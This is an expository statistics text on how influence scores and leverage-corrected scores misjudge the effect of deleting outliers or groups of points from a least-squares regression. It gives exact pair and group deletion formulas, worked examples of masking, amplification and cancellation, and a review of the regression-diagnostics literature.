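Suppose an analyst wants to know whether deleting one point can make the second coefficient positive. They would look for a point with a large negative removal effect. Going by the influence scores, they would choose (5, 6), but deleting it only moves the coefficient from −0.308 to −0.25. Deleting the outlier moves it to 0.5.

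An outlier that the influence score misses can be close to the origin. At $\lambda = 3$, the outlier (3, 0) is closer to the origin than either of the other points, yet its score is already less than half the size of the score for (5, 6), and deleting it still flips the sign. The covariates (3, 4) and (5, 6) lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, so the data contain little information perpendicular to that direction. The point (3, 0) supplies most of that information and has a leverage of 0.99.

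In a regression with one coefficient and no intercept, the limit does not determine the ranking, because the constraint fixes the only coefficient and all scores tend to zero. The ranking then depends on the scores' relative sizes as they shrink. If the other points have a sum of squares $S$ and a slope $b$ without the outlier, then for large $L$ an outlier at $(L, cL)$ has a score of about $S(c - b)/L^2$, and an ordinary point $(x_j, y_j)$ has a score of about $x_j(y_j - c x_j)/L^2$. In the running example these are $20/L^2$ for the outlier and $29/L^2$ for (1, 30), so the outlier ranks below that point however far out it moves. In a larger data set, $S$ is usually much bigger than any one point's term, and the outlier ranks first.

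With several coefficients, every score for the coefficient the analyst tracks also tends to zero if the outlier lies exactly along that coefficient's covariate, because the constraint then fixes the coefficient. To check how general their result is, Huang and colleagues simulated 5,000 data sets in each of 3, 6 and 9 dimensions, with 1,000 points and a random direction for the outlier. The limiting score of a randomly chosen ordinary point was never zero. This is weak evidence, because a random direction has no chance of lining up exactly with a covariate, and a non-zero limit can still be too small to matter.

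### One distant point among a thousand

In their main experiment on this failure, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 points with covariates from a standard normal distribution and responses equal to minus the covariate plus standard normal noise. They added one point at $(10^6, 10^6)$ and fitted a line with an intercept. The slope is almost exactly 1 with the added point and about −1 without it. They then used several methods to look for the single deletion that would lower the slope most.

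The influence scores selected an ordinary point. They predicted a slope of 0.999 after its removal, and the refit gave the same value. Leverage-corrected scores selected the outlier and correctly predicted the sign change. So did NetApprox, an algorithm that solves a series of linear programs to find a small set of points whose removal brings a coefficient to zero. A related integer program, run in the commercial solver Gurobi, returned 63 points when only one deletion was allowed. It returned just the outlier when the authors started it from the solution of an easier version of the problem.

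They also recorded how the scores change as the outlier moves away from the rest.

| Outlier at $x = y =$ | Outlier's influence score | Outlier's exact effect | Largest score of an ordinary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.0034 |
| 100 | 0.164 | 1.85 | 0.00011 |
| $10^4$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.03 | $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| $10^6$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-9}$ | 2.03 | $7.6 \times 10^{-9}$ |

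The outlier's score falls faster than the others because the model has an intercept. All the scores approach zero, so the non-zero limit in Proposition 4.3 does not cause this failure. With an intercept, the multiplier for the slope depends on a point's distance from the covariate mean, and the outlier shifts that mean towards itself. When the outlier is at $10^6$, the mean is about 999, while the ordinary points all lie within a few units of zero. Their distance from the mean grows in proportion to $L$, which partly offsets the $L^2$ growth of the sum of squares. An ordinary point with residual $r_j$ therefore has a score of about $-r_j/(1000L)$. The outlier's score is about $2000/L^2$, where 2000 is the sum of squares of the ordinary points multiplied by the difference between the two slopes.

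The two formulas cross at roughly $L = 260{,}000$, so in this data set the scores lead to the wrong point only when an outlier is more than about 260,000 standard deviations away. A mix-up between grams and tonnes in both columns could produce such an outlier, but few natural variables would. The crossing distance grows roughly with the square of the number of points, so for 100 points of the same kind it would be a few thousand standard deviations.

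The predicted change becomes inaccurate at a much smaller outlier than the ranking does. With the outlier at 100, its score is still the largest by a factor of more than a thousand, but the predicted drop in the slope is 0.16 when the true drop is 1.85. Huang and colleagues call this a failure without re-run, meaning that some deletion would change the conclusion but the approximation predicts that none would. In a failure with re-run, the analyst also deletes the suggested points and refits, and the conclusion still does not change. One refit would reveal the problem when the outlier is at 100, but not when it is at $10^6$.

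The ranking failure disappeared when Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment without the intercept. The scores identified the outlier even at $10^6$, but the slope predicted from them after its removal was 1.000, whereas the refit gave −1.033. The formulas for one coefficient explain why the outlier was identified correctly: its score is still about $2000/L^2$, but an ordinary point's is now at most a few tens divided by $L^2$.

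The correction itself also becomes less reliable at extreme leverage. When the authors placed the outlier at $10^8$, the computed exact effect rose from 2.03 to 2.18, although the true effect hardly changes at that distance. Rounding error is the likely cause, since $1 - h$ is then about $10^{-13}$, close to the precision limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. Deleting such an extreme point and refitting is safer than dividing by $1 - h$.

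### Outliers that the score still finds

A point can have high leverage, flip the sign of a coefficient and still come first by influence score. Huang and colleagues found such a case in measurements of saltmarsh sparrows. They took a random tenth of 1,295 records, about 130 birds, and fitted a regression with an intercept and covariates for head, wing and beak length. One bird stands apart. Its record may describe another species, contain a typing error or be correct. Deleting it changes the coefficient on head length from −0.69 to 0.399.

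The influence scores ranked this bird first but predicted a coefficient of −0.401 after its removal. Refitting without the bird changes the coefficient's sign, which an analyst who relied on the prediction would have missed. The score implies a removal effect of −0.29, while the exact effect is −1.09. Since their ratio equals $1 - h$, the bird's leverage must be about 0.73. At that leverage, the score misses almost three quarters of the effect but still ranks above the other birds' scores. NetApprox found the synthetic outlier but chose the wrong bird here.

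A milder example in the same paper uses a forestry data set with 101 points, after the authors duplicated nine of them. Deleting one point changes a slope from 0.170 to −0.012. The score identified the right point and predicted a slope of 0.017. The point's leverage, worked out in the same way, is only about 0.16, so the prediction was close, but it had the wrong sign.

A point that is extreme only in its response does not cause this problem, because it has the same leverage as an ordinary point with the same covariates. Adding (1, 1000) to the four original points of the running example raises the slope from −1 to 90, so the new point's exact effect is 91. Its leverage is only $1/11$, so the fitted line stays far from it, leaving a residual of 910. Its score is 82.7, which is 9 per cent below the exact effect but far larger than any other point's score.

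### Telling harmful outliers from harmless ones

Leverage reveals an outlier that the influence score misses. According to a statistics handout from Carnegie Mellon University, a leverage of $2P/N$, twice the average, is worrisomely large. In the five-point example, that threshold is 0.4, and the point (10, 10) has a leverage of 0.909. In the sparrow data, the threshold is about 0.06.

Harmless outliers exceed the threshold too. A fifth point at (10, −10) would have the same leverage as (10, 10), but removing it would not change the fitted line, because it lies exactly on the line that fits the other four. Yatracos (2018), in *The Derivative of Influence Function, Location Breakdown Point, Group Influence*, calls a distant point a good leverage case if it lies near the line that the rest of the data follow, and a bad leverage case if it forces the line to change drastically as it moves further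 out. Both kinds have small residuals and small influence scores.

Yatracos proposes to tell them apart by fitting the data a second time, minimising the sum of absolute errors instead of squared ones. As a bad leverage case moves out, its least-squares residual shrinks drastically, while its residual in the second fit shrinks less. A distant point whose absolute-error residual is, say, double its least-squares residual is therefore suspect. Yatracos's theory also accounts for a limit to this comparison. If the point is extreme enough, the absolute-error line passes through it, so its residual in the second fit is zero. In the running example this happens as soon as $L$ exceeds 4. The warning pattern is therefore absent in exactly the cases where the influence score fails worst.

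The deleted residual, $r_i/(1 - h_i)$, is a more direct check. It is a point's residual from the line fitted without that point, and it equals 20 for (10, 10) and 0 for (10, −10). A Saylor Academy course text uses this kind of residual when it describes its most influential observation as having both the largest leverage and the largest residual. The exact effect of removing a point is $a_i$ times its deleted residual, so this check finds any single outlier that matters, though it can miss one that has a second outlier close beside it.

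## Estimating the effect of removing a pair of points

Deleting points one at a time can miss two outliers that lie close together, because the remaining one keeps the fitted line near both. The exact effect of removing both can still be calculated from the original fit. The calculation uses the residuals $r_i$, multipliers $a_i$ and leverages $h_i$ that give the single-point effects. The only other quantity it needs is the cross-leverage $h_{ij}$, which measures how much the fitted value at one point changes per unit change in the response at the other.

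### Deriving the exact effect

Let $\hat\beta_{-ij}$ be the coefficients after deleting points $i$ and $j$. Let $d_i = y_i - x_i^\top \hat\beta_{-ij}$ and $d_j = y_j - x_j^\top \hat\beta_{-ij}$ be the two points' residuals from that fit. With $A = X^\top X$ as before, the refitted coefficients satisfy

$$(A - x_i x_i^\top - x_j x_j^\top)\,\hat\beta_{-ij} = X^\top y - x_i y_i - x_j y_j .$$

Moving the two subtracted matrices to the right-hand side gives $A\hat\beta_{-ij} = X^\top y - x_i d_i - x_j d_j$. The original coefficients satisfy $A\hat\beta = X^\top y$, so the difference is

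$$A\,(\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-ij}) = x_i d_i + x_j d_j .$$

The effect on coefficient $p$ of removing both points is therefore $a_i d_i + a_j d_j$. As in the exact formula for a single point, each term is a point's multiplier times its deleted residual, but both residuals now come from the fit without either point.

The original fit determines these residuals. Multiplying the last equation by $x_i^\top A^{-1}$ turns its left-hand side into $d_i - r_i$ and its right-hand side into $h_i d_i + h_{ij} d_j$. Doing the same with $x_j$ gives a second equation, and together they read

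$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 - h_i & -h_{ij} \\ -h_{ij} & 1 - h_j \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} d_i \\ d_j \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} r_i \\ r_j \end{pmatrix} .$$

Write $D = (1 - h_i)(1 - h_j) - h_{ij}^2$ for the determinant of this matrix. The solution is

$$d_i = \frac{(1 - h_j)\, r_i + h_{ij}\, r_j}{D}, \qquad d_j = \frac{(1 - h_i)\, r_j + h_{ij}\, r_i}{D} .$$

Now let $\Delta_i = a_i r_i/(1 - h_i)$ be the exact effect of removing point $i$ alone, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the exact effect of removing both. Substituting the two residuals gives the formula that Hu and colleagues derive for predictions:

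$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{(1 - h_i)(1 - h_j)(\Delta_i + \Delta_j) + h_{ij}\,(a_i r_j + a_j r_i)}{(1 - h_i)(1 - h_j) - h_{ij}^2} .$$

The determinant is positive as long as the remaining points determine all the coefficients, and zero if they do not.

Both additive approximations simplify the two-by-two matrix. Summing the influence scores replaces it with the identity matrix, which ignores leverage. Summing the leverage-corrected scores keeps the diagonal but sets the cross-leverage to zero. Neither approximation saves much computation for a pair. A data set of 400 points has 79,800 pairs, and the exact formula gives the effect of removing each pair after fitting the regression only once.

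### When single effects add up

The gap between the joint effect and the sum of the exact single effects is

$$\Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j = \frac{h_{ij}}{D}\Big[\, h_{ij}(\Delta_i + \Delta_j) + a_i r_j + a_j r_i \Big] .$$

Two terms can make the effect of removing a pair differ from the sum of the single effects. The squared cross-leverage reduces the denominator of the pair formula, which always magnifies the result. The cross term, $h_{ij}(a_i r_j + a_j r_i)$, multiplies each point's multiplier by the other point's residual and can have either sign. If the cross-leverage is zero, both terms are zero and the single effects add up exactly. Otherwise they add up only if the cross term happens to offset the magnification from the smaller denominator.

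The microcredit regression contains many pairs with zero cross-leverage. It fits a separate average to each arm of the trial, so a household's profit in one arm does not affect the fitted value in the other. The effect of removing one household from each arm is therefore exactly the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Two households in the same arm have a cross-leverage equal to their leverage, which is tiny.

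When the cross-leverage is not zero, removing two points can change a coefficient even if removing either one alone does not. For example, fitting a line with an intercept to the five points (−2, 0), (−1, −3), (0, 6), (1, −3) and (2, 0) gives y = 0. Deleting (2, 0) leaves the slope unchanged because the point lies on the line. Deleting (0, 6) also leaves it unchanged because, although the point is far above the line, it is at the covariate mean, where its multiplier for the slope is zero. Deleting both changes the slope to −0.857. This change comes entirely from the cross term, which multiplies the large residual of (0, 6) by the large multiplier of (2, 0). Rescaling the single effects cannot recover it, since both are zero.

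Two points with low leverage also have a low cross-leverage. Huang and colleagues show that

$$|h_{ij}| \le \sqrt{h_i h_j} ,$$

so two points with leverages of 0.01 have a cross-leverage of at most 0.01. The gap is then usually small, although the products $a_i r_j$ and $a_j r_i$ can be much larger than the scores themselves, as they are in the five-point example.

Two points can interact strongly even when their cross-leverage is small, because the gap is divided by $D$, which is also small when either leverage is close to 1. Adding the point (100, 100) to the four points of the running example, (1, 30), (1, −30), (2, −5) and (2, 0), gives a slope of 0.998. The new point has a leverage of 0.999, and its cross-leverage with (2, −5) is only 0.02. Deleting (100, 100) alone lowers the slope by 1.998, and deleting (2, −5) alone raises it by 0.001. Deleting both lowers it by 0.998, about half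 the sum of the single effects, because deleting (2, −5) after (100, 100) raises the slope by 1 instead of 0.001.

### Amplification between neighbouring outliers

Amplification means the joint effect is larger than the sum of the single effects. Adding the point (10, 10) twice to the four original points of the running example shows how large the difference can be. The sum of squares becomes 210 and the sum of products 190, so the slope is 0.905. Each copy has a residual of 0.952, a multiplier of 0.048 and a leverage of 0.476.

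| Estimate for removing both copies | Effect on slope | Slope it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of influence scores | 0.091 | 0.814 |
| Sum of exact single effects | 0.173 | 0.732 |
| Exact joint effect | 1.905 | −1.000 |

Deleting one copy lowers the slope only from 0.905 to 0.818, because the remaining copy keeps the slope high. Deleting the second copy then lowers it from 0.818 to −1. Adding the exact effects of deleting each copy alone counts the small first drop twice and leaves out the large second one. The leverage correction doesn't fix this, because it only gives the effect of deleting one copy while the other stays.

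In the pair formula, the joint effect is 11 times the sum of the single effects, mainly because the denominator is smaller. The squared cross-leverage reduces the denominator from 0.274 to 0.048, which multiplies the result by 5.8. The cross term increases the numerator by a factor of 1.9.

The copies also rank below an ordinary point. Deleting (1, 30) alone lowers the slope by 0.139, compared with 0.087 for either copy of (10, 10). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether deleting two points can make the slope negative, and deletes the two with the largest exact single effects, (1, 30) and one copy of (10, 10). The sum of the single effects predicts a slope of 0.679 and a refit gives 0.550, so the analyst wrongly concludes that deleting two points can't make the slope negative.

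Moving the two copies further out, to $(L, L)$, makes the additive estimates worse.

| $L$ | Leverage of each copy | Sum of scores | Sum of exact single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.278 | 0.303 | 0.333 |
| $\sqrt{10}$ | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| 10 | 0.476 | 0.091 | 0.173 | 1.905 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.999 |

In Proposition 4.4, Huang and colleagues prove this pattern for any data set with one covariate and no intercept, provided at least one point besides the two outliers has a non-zero covariate. The outliers lie at $(L, L)$ and $(L, L + \delta)$, where $\delta$ is fixed, so they need not coincide. As $L$ grows, the sum of the exact single effects tends to zero, while the true joint effect tends to $1 - b$, where $b$ is the slope fitted to the other points.

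Writing $S$ for the other points' sum of squares, the joint effect works out as

$$\Delta_{12} = \frac{2L^2(1 - b) + \delta L}{S + 2L^2}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 = \frac{S}{S + L^2}\,\Delta_{12} .$$

The fraction $S/(S + L^2)$ is the sum of squares left after deleting both outliers divided by the sum left after deleting only one. At $L = 10$ in the running example it is 10/110, so the single effects account for 9 per cent of the joint effect. Adding more ordinary points increases $S$, so the failure starts at a larger $L$, as with a single outlier.

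A small gap between the outliers can give their individual effects opposite signs. With the two points at (100, 100) and (100, 101), the slope is 1.004. The line passes between them, so deleting the upper point lowers the slope by 0.006 and deleting the lower one raises it by 0.004. Deleting both lowers it by 2.004, but an analyst looking for deletions that lower the slope would rule out the lower point because deleting it alone raises the slope.

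With identical copies, the joint effect has a simple form for any number of coefficients. Suppose a point appears $c$ times, each copy having leverage $h$ and influence score $s$. Deleting all the copies subtracts $c\,x x^\top$ from $X^\top X$, and the algebra for a single point then gives a joint effect of $cs/(1 - ch)$. This is the earlier formula for removing a fraction $t$ of a point, with $t$ equal to $c$. Dividing it by the exact effect of removing one copy gives Proposition 3.4 of Hu and colleagues:

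$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}} = \frac{c\,(1 - h)}{1 - ch} > c .$$

For two copies, the ratio of the joint effect to the effect of removing one is 2.02 at a leverage of 0.01, 2.25 at 0.1 and 6 at 0.4. It grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$, the highest leverage that each of $c$ copies can have. A larger cluster is therefore harder to spot from its members' leverages. If ten copies each have a leverage of 0.09, their joint effect is 91 times the effect of removing one, but the leverage correction increases each score by only 10 per cent.

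### Why one coefficient always gives amplification

In a regression with one coefficient, two points whose influence scores have the same sign always amplify each other. The proof is short. The leverages are $h_i = x_i^2/\sum x_k^2$ and the cross-leverage is $h_{ij} = x_i x_j/\sum x_k^2$, so $h_{ij}^2 = h_i h_j$ and the determinant $D$ reduces to $1 - h_i - h_j$. The joint effect becomes

$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{s_i + s_j}{1 - h_i - h_j} = \frac{s_i}{1 - h_i - h_j} + \frac{s_j}{1 - h_i - h_j} .$$

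Suppose both scores are positive. Neither covariate can then be zero, so both leverages are positive, and

$$\frac{s_i}{1 - h_i - h_j} > \frac{s_i}{1 - h_i} > s_i .$$

The same inequalities hold for $j$. Adding the inequalities for $i$ and $j$ shows that the joint effect exceeds the sum of the exact single effects, which exceeds the sum of the scores. If both scores are negative, the same argument applies to their absolute values. In this setting, the leverage correction always brings the additive estimate closer to the truth, though the corrected estimate may still be much too small in magnitude.

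The guarantee does not hold if the scores have opposite signs. For example, if two points have scores of 1 and −0.9 and leverages of 0.1 and 0.5, the exact effects of removing each point alone are 1.11 and −1.80. These sum to −0.69, but the effect of removing both points is 0.25. The sum of the plain scores, 0.1, is too small but has the right sign.

### Cancellation between points that pull the same way

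With two or more coefficients, a pair can show the opposite behavior, called cancellation, in which deleting either point alone lowers the coefficient but deleting both lowers it less than deleting just one of them. The proof above rules this out when there is only one coefficient, because two points whose individual effects have the same sign then have a joint effect larger than either individual effect.

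In a regression with two covariates and no intercept, scaled so that $X^\top X$ is the identity matrix, a point's multiplier for a coefficient is its value of the matching covariate, and the cross-leverage of two points is the dot product of their covariates. One such regression has four points. Point 1 has covariates (0.3, 0.7) and a residual of 1, and point 2 has covariates (0.3, −0.7) and a residual of 0.2. Both have a leverage of $0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58$, and their cross-leverage is $0.09 - 0.49 = -0.40$. The other two points are at (0.906, 0), with a residual of −0.398, and at (0, 0.141), with a residual of −3.96.

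For the first coefficient, both multipliers are 0.3, so the scores are 0.3 and 0.06. Dividing by $1 - 0.58 = 0.42$ gives exact single effects of 0.714 and 0.143. The joint effect is

$$\frac{0.42 \times (0.3 + 0.06) - 0.40 \times (0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 1)}{0.42^2 - 0.40^2} = \frac{0.1512 - 0.1440}{0.0164} = 0.439 .$$

The cross term removes 95 per cent of the numerator. The small denominator then magnifies what remains, but not by enough to restore it.

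Following the deletions one at a time shows where the effect goes. Once point $i$ has gone, the other point's residual, multiplier and leverage change to

$$r_j + \frac{h_{ij}\, r_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad a_j + \frac{h_{ij}\, a_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad h_j + \frac{h_{ij}^2}{1 - h_i} .$$

Deleting point 1 lowers the coefficient by 0.714. Point 2 was 0.2 above the original fit but is 0.752 below the new one. Its multiplier shrinks from 0.3 to 0.014 but keeps its sign, and its leverage rises to 0.961. Deleting point 2 next therefore raises the coefficient by 0.275, whereas deleting it alone would have lowered the coefficient by 0.143. Deleting both points lowers the coefficient by 0.439.

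This holds for a wide range of residuals. If point 2 has residual $\rho$ and everything else about the pair stays the same, the joint effect is $0.366(1 + \rho)$, which is below the 0.714 from deleting point 1 alone for every $\rho$ less than 0.95. When $\rho = 0$, deleting point 2 alone has no effect, but deleting both points has about half the effect of deleting point 1 alone.

The outcome depends on which coefficient the analyst tracks. For the second coefficient, the multipliers are 0.7 and −0.7, and the same two points greatly amplify each other's effects.

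| Estimate for removing both points | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of influence scores | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Sum of exact single effects | 0.857 | 1.333 |
| Exact joint effect | 0.439 | 28 |

Points 1 and 2 account for 98 per cent of the sum of squares for the second covariate. If either remains, it largely determines the second coefficient. If both are removed, only the point at (0, 0.141) carries any information about that coefficient, and its large residual moves the estimate far from its original value.

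For the first coefficient, the sum of the plain scores differs from the joint effect by 0.079, while the sum of the corrected scores differs from it by 0.418. The leverage correction makes the joint estimate worse even though it makes each single effect exact. The plain scores come closer because they understate each point's own effect and also leave out the cancellation, and these two errors partly offset each other. An analyst cannot rely on this, as the second coefficient shows.

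### How exact single effects select the wrong points

The exact effects of removing each point alone do not add up to the effect of removing both, so ranking points by their single effects can select the wrong pair. Hu and colleagues prove this separately for amplification and cancellation, using the set-up of their single-point theorem. In that set-up, only A and B lie off the true line or plane, and B's distance from it divided by A's determines which prediction is tracked.

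Their Theorem 3.5 covers amplification. Suppose that A and B each appear $c$ times, with $c$ at least 2, and that A has the higher leverage. Then for some ratio of the distances, the ranking selects the $c$ copies of B although removing the $c$ copies of A raises the prediction more. This happens when each copy of B has the larger effect on its own, but not by too much:

$$1 < \frac{\Delta_B}{\Delta_A} < \frac{(1 - c h_B)(1 - h_A)}{(1 - c h_A)(1 - h_B)} .$$

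The upper limit comes from the ratio for identical copies, and it exceeds 1 whenever $h_A > h_B$. As in the single-point theorem, some ratio of distances always puts $\Delta_B/\Delta_A$ inside the window. With two copies each and leverages of 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, the limit is 2.67. Deleting one copy of B can then have more than twice the effect of deleting one copy of A, even though deleting both copies of A has a larger effect than deleting both copies of B. With leverages of 0.05 and 0.01, the limit falls to 1.04, so choosing the wrong pair makes little difference.

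Theorem 3.6 covers cancellation and does not require copies of points. If the cross-leverage between A and B is not zero, there is some ratio of distances at which A and B are the only points that raise the prediction when removed individually, yet removing both raises it less than removing B alone. Ranking points by their exact individual effects and choosing at most two therefore selects both, even though removing only B would raise the prediction more. In this situation, A and B lie on the same side of the line if the cross-leverage is negative and on opposite sides if it is positive.

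Neither theorem says how common such failures are, but the proof of Theorem 3.6 gives some idea. For a negative cross-leverage, cancellation occurs when the ratio of B's distance to A's lies between

$$\frac{h_A(1 - h_B) + h_{AB}^2}{|h_{AB}|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{h_A}{|h_{AB}|} .$$

The width of this window, as a share of its upper end, is $h_B - h_{AB}^2/h_A$. This is always less than B's leverage, so if B has a leverage of 0.01, the window is less than 1 per cent wide. The window also lies next to the ratio at which A's own effect vanishes, so in low-leverage data the extra point that the ranking selects does little harm. One non-zero cross-leverage can break the guarantee for ranking by exact single effects, which is why Hu and colleagues conclude that the method is fragile, but large errors of this kind also need large leverages.

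### Masking in the older literature

Statisticians have long called these interactions masking. In *An adaptive, automatic multiple-case deletion technique for detecting influence in regression*, Roberts, Zheng and Martin describe a masked observation as one that becomes influential only after other observations are deleted. The duplicated outlier at (10, 10) fits this description, since the effect of deleting one copy rises from 0.087 to 1.818 once the other is deleted. Atkinson (2009) also warns, in *Regression Diagnostics and the Forward Search 1*, that deletion diagnostics may fail when a data set contains several similar outliers.

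Huang and colleagues trace the problem to Hampel's 1974 paper on the influence curve, where he noted that masking makes multiple outliers hard to identify. To address this, Belsley, Kuh and Welsch suggested removing outliers one step at a time in *Regression Diagnostics* (1980), and Gray and Ling (1984) searched for groups using the cross-leverages. Atkinson (1986) first fitted subsamples by least median of squares, which minimises the median squared residual instead of the sum, so that a few outliers have little effect on the fit. He then used single-point measures to confirm which of the suspected points were outliers.

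Chatterjee and Hadi (1988) and Lawrance (1995) found that, when a pair of points is deleted, masking depends on the residuals, leverages and cross-leverages, all of which appear in the pair formula. Lawrance distinguished the joint influence of two points from the conditional influence of one point after the other is removed. The joint effect equals the first point's single effect plus the second point's conditional effect. In the cancellation example, the conditional effect of point 2 is $0.439 - 0.714 = -0.275$, although its single effect is 0.143.

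Welsch and Kuh, who co-wrote the 1980 book, had already found masking in real data. Their *Linear Regression Diagnostics* (1977) analysed the savings rates of fifty countries, averaged over 1960 to 1970, by regressing savings on income per head, its growth rate and the shares of young and old people in the population. Libya had high leverage and strongly influenced the coefficients. When they deleted Libya and recomputed the diagnostics, Jamaica appeared as a prominent leverage point for the first time and had the largest influence of any remaining country on the coefficients as a whole.

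The growth rates suggest why. Libya's income grew by 16.71 per cent a year, Jamaica's by 10.23 per cent, and Japan's, the next highest, by 8.21 per cent. With Libya in the data, Jamaica was not the most extreme country, and Libya pulled the fit in the same direction as Jamaica did. Deleting a point cannot lower another point's leverage, because the update above adds $h_{ij}^2/(1 - h_i)$ to it.

Welsch and Kuh found that the full-data fit had contained a clue. They wrote the determinant in the pair formula as

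$$D = (1 - h_i)(1 - h_j)\left(1 - \text{cor}^2(r_i, r_j)\right) ,$$

where the last factor contains the squared correlation between the two residuals, assuming uncorrelated errors with equal variance. A high correlation signals a small determinant and so a pair that may interact strongly. Libya and Jamaica had a squared correlation of 0.173, the highest of any pair of countries. For the two copies of (10, 10) the figure is 0.83, and for the cancelling pair it is 0.91.

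The correlation depends only on the covariates, so it doesn't show whether the two deletions amplify or cancel each other. It can also be modest when the interaction matters. It is 0.125 in the five-point example, where neither deletion had any effect alone. The pair formula uses the same cross-leverages and gives the actual effect of removing both points.

A masked point may have nothing wrong with it. Welsch and Kuh, for example, concluded that Jamaica was not especially troublesome. They also cautioned that deleting the worst point and re-examining the rest, an early form of greedy removal, does not fully solve the problem of groups of points.

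## Estimating the effect of removing a larger group

The exact formula for a pair extends to a group of any size. The two-by-two matrix of leverages and cross-leverages becomes a larger one, with a row and a column for each deleted point. Inverting that matrix gives the exact effect of removing the group.

### Two forms of the exact formula

Let $S$ be a group of $k$ points. Stack their covariates as the rows of a matrix $X_S$, their residuals from the original fit as a vector $r_S$, and their multipliers as a vector $a_S$. The group's block of the hat matrix is

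$$H_S = X_S (X^\top X)^{-1} X_S^\top ,$$

with the leverages on its diagonal and the cross-leverages everywhere else. The argument for a pair carries over line by line. The group's deleted residuals $d_S$, measured from the fit without any of its members, satisfy $(I - H_S)\,d_S = r_S$, and the removal effect on coefficient $p$ is $a_S^\top d_S$. Therefore

$$\Delta_S = a_S^\top (I - H_S)^{-1} r_S .$$

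Hu and colleagues prove this formula for predictions. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) applies the same inverse to whole clusters of observations, such as all the records from one school or village.

The other form comes from subtracting the group's contribution from the equations that define the original fit. If $X_{-S}$ holds the covariates of the remaining points, then

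$$X_{-S}^\top X_{-S}\,(\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S}) = X_S^\top r_S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S = \left[(X_{-S}^\top X_{-S})^{-1}\right]_p X_S^\top r_S .$$

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, give a short proof of this version for any number of coefficients. With one coefficient and no intercept, it reduces to the earlier ratio for a single point, with sums over the group:

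$$\Delta_S = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{j \notin S} x_j^2} .$$

In their later paper, Konrad and Kuschnig describe the numerator as the score removed from the fit and the denominator as the curvature that remains. Curvature is how sharply the sum of squared errors rises as the slope moves away from its best value. The removed score differs from the influence scores, which are already divided by the curvature of the full data.

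In the six-point data set with two copies of (10, 10), the slope is 0.905. Deleting both copies and the point (1, 30) removes a score of 48.1 and leaves a sum of squares of 9, so the effect is $48.1/9 = 5.35$ and the slope falls to −4.44. The influence scores of the three points add up to only $48.1/210 = 0.23$. The numerator and the denominator are each additive over points, but their ratio is not. The point (1, 30) contributes 29.1 to the numerator. Deleting it alone leaves a sum of squares of 209 and lowers the slope by 0.14, but deleting it after the two copies lowers the slope by 3.44 because the remaining sum of squares is only 9.

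The two forms give identical answers, but the first requires solving a system of $k$ equations and the second a system of $P$ equations, where $P$ is the number of coefficients. The first therefore takes less computation for groups smaller than $P$, and the second takes less for larger ones. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that for a large cluster, even computing and storing $H_S$ can be difficult. A cluster of 10,000 records produces a matrix with 100 million entries, while the second form needs only a 20-by-20 matrix if the regression has 20 coefficients.

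### When the remaining data no longer determine the fit

Both forms are undefined in the same cases, because $I - H_S$ is singular exactly when $X_{-S}^\top X_{-S}$ is. Removing a group can make these matrices singular even if none of its members has high leverage. Suppose a regression's only covariates are an indicator for each village, and one village contains ten households, each with a leverage of 0.1. Their residuals sum to zero, so their influence scores for the village's coefficient do too, as do their leverage-corrected scores. Both additive approximations therefore give an effect of zero for deleting the village, even though no data remain to estimate its coefficient.

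*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, points out that the remaining matrix is singular whenever the regression includes an indicator for the deleted cluster. That indicator is zero for every remaining point. If the other coefficients are still uniquely determined, the analyst can drop the indicator and refit.

Konrad and Kuschnig also propose ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients by adding a positive constant to the diagonal of the matrix. This guarantees that the matrix has an inverse. The result then applies to the ridge regression instead of the original one, so the residuals in the formula must come from the ridge fit. Once the village is removed, only the penalty affects its coefficient, which becomes zero.

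### Expanding the formula as a series

For a single point, the exact effect is the sum of the geometric series $s_i(1 + h_i + h_i^2 + \dots)$. The inverse for a group has a matching expansion:

$$(I - H_S)^{-1} = I + H_S + H_S^2 + \cdots, \qquad \Delta_S = a_S^\top r_S + a_S^\top H_S\, r_S + a_S^\top H_S^2\, r_S + \cdots .$$

The first term is the sum of the influence scores. The second is the sum of $a_i h_{ij} r_j$ over every ordered pair of points in the group, including each point paired with itself, so it depends on both leverages and cross-leverages.

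Hu and colleagues prove that stopping after $q$ terms gives the Taylor approximation of order $q$ in the group's weight. Partial removal shows why. If a fraction $t$ of every point in the group goes, the effect is

$$t\,a_S^\top (I - tH_S)^{-1} r_S = t\,a_S^\top r_S + t^2 a_S^\top H_S\, r_S + t^3 a_S^\top H_S^2\, r_S + \cdots ,$$

and setting $t = 1$ recovers the series. The sum of leverage-corrected scores is not one of these truncations. It includes every power of each point's own leverage but leaves out all the cross-leverages.

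How fast the series converges depends on the eigenvalues of $H_S$. An eigenvector of $H_S$ is a pattern of values across the group's points that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. All the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. Write $\lambda_m$ for the $m$-th eigenvalue, and $\alpha_m$ and $\rho_m$ for the components of $a_S$ and $r_S$ along its eigenvector, scaled to length 1. Then

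$$\Delta_S = \sum_m \frac{\alpha_m \rho_m}{1 - \lambda_m} .$$

Each pattern thus behaves like a single point with influence score $\alpha_m \rho_m$ and leverage $\lambda_m$, and the patterns do not interact. After $q$ terms, the relative error in a pattern's contribution is $\lambda_m^q$. The series converges if the largest eigenvalue is below 1, which is also the condition for the remaining data to determine all the coefficients.

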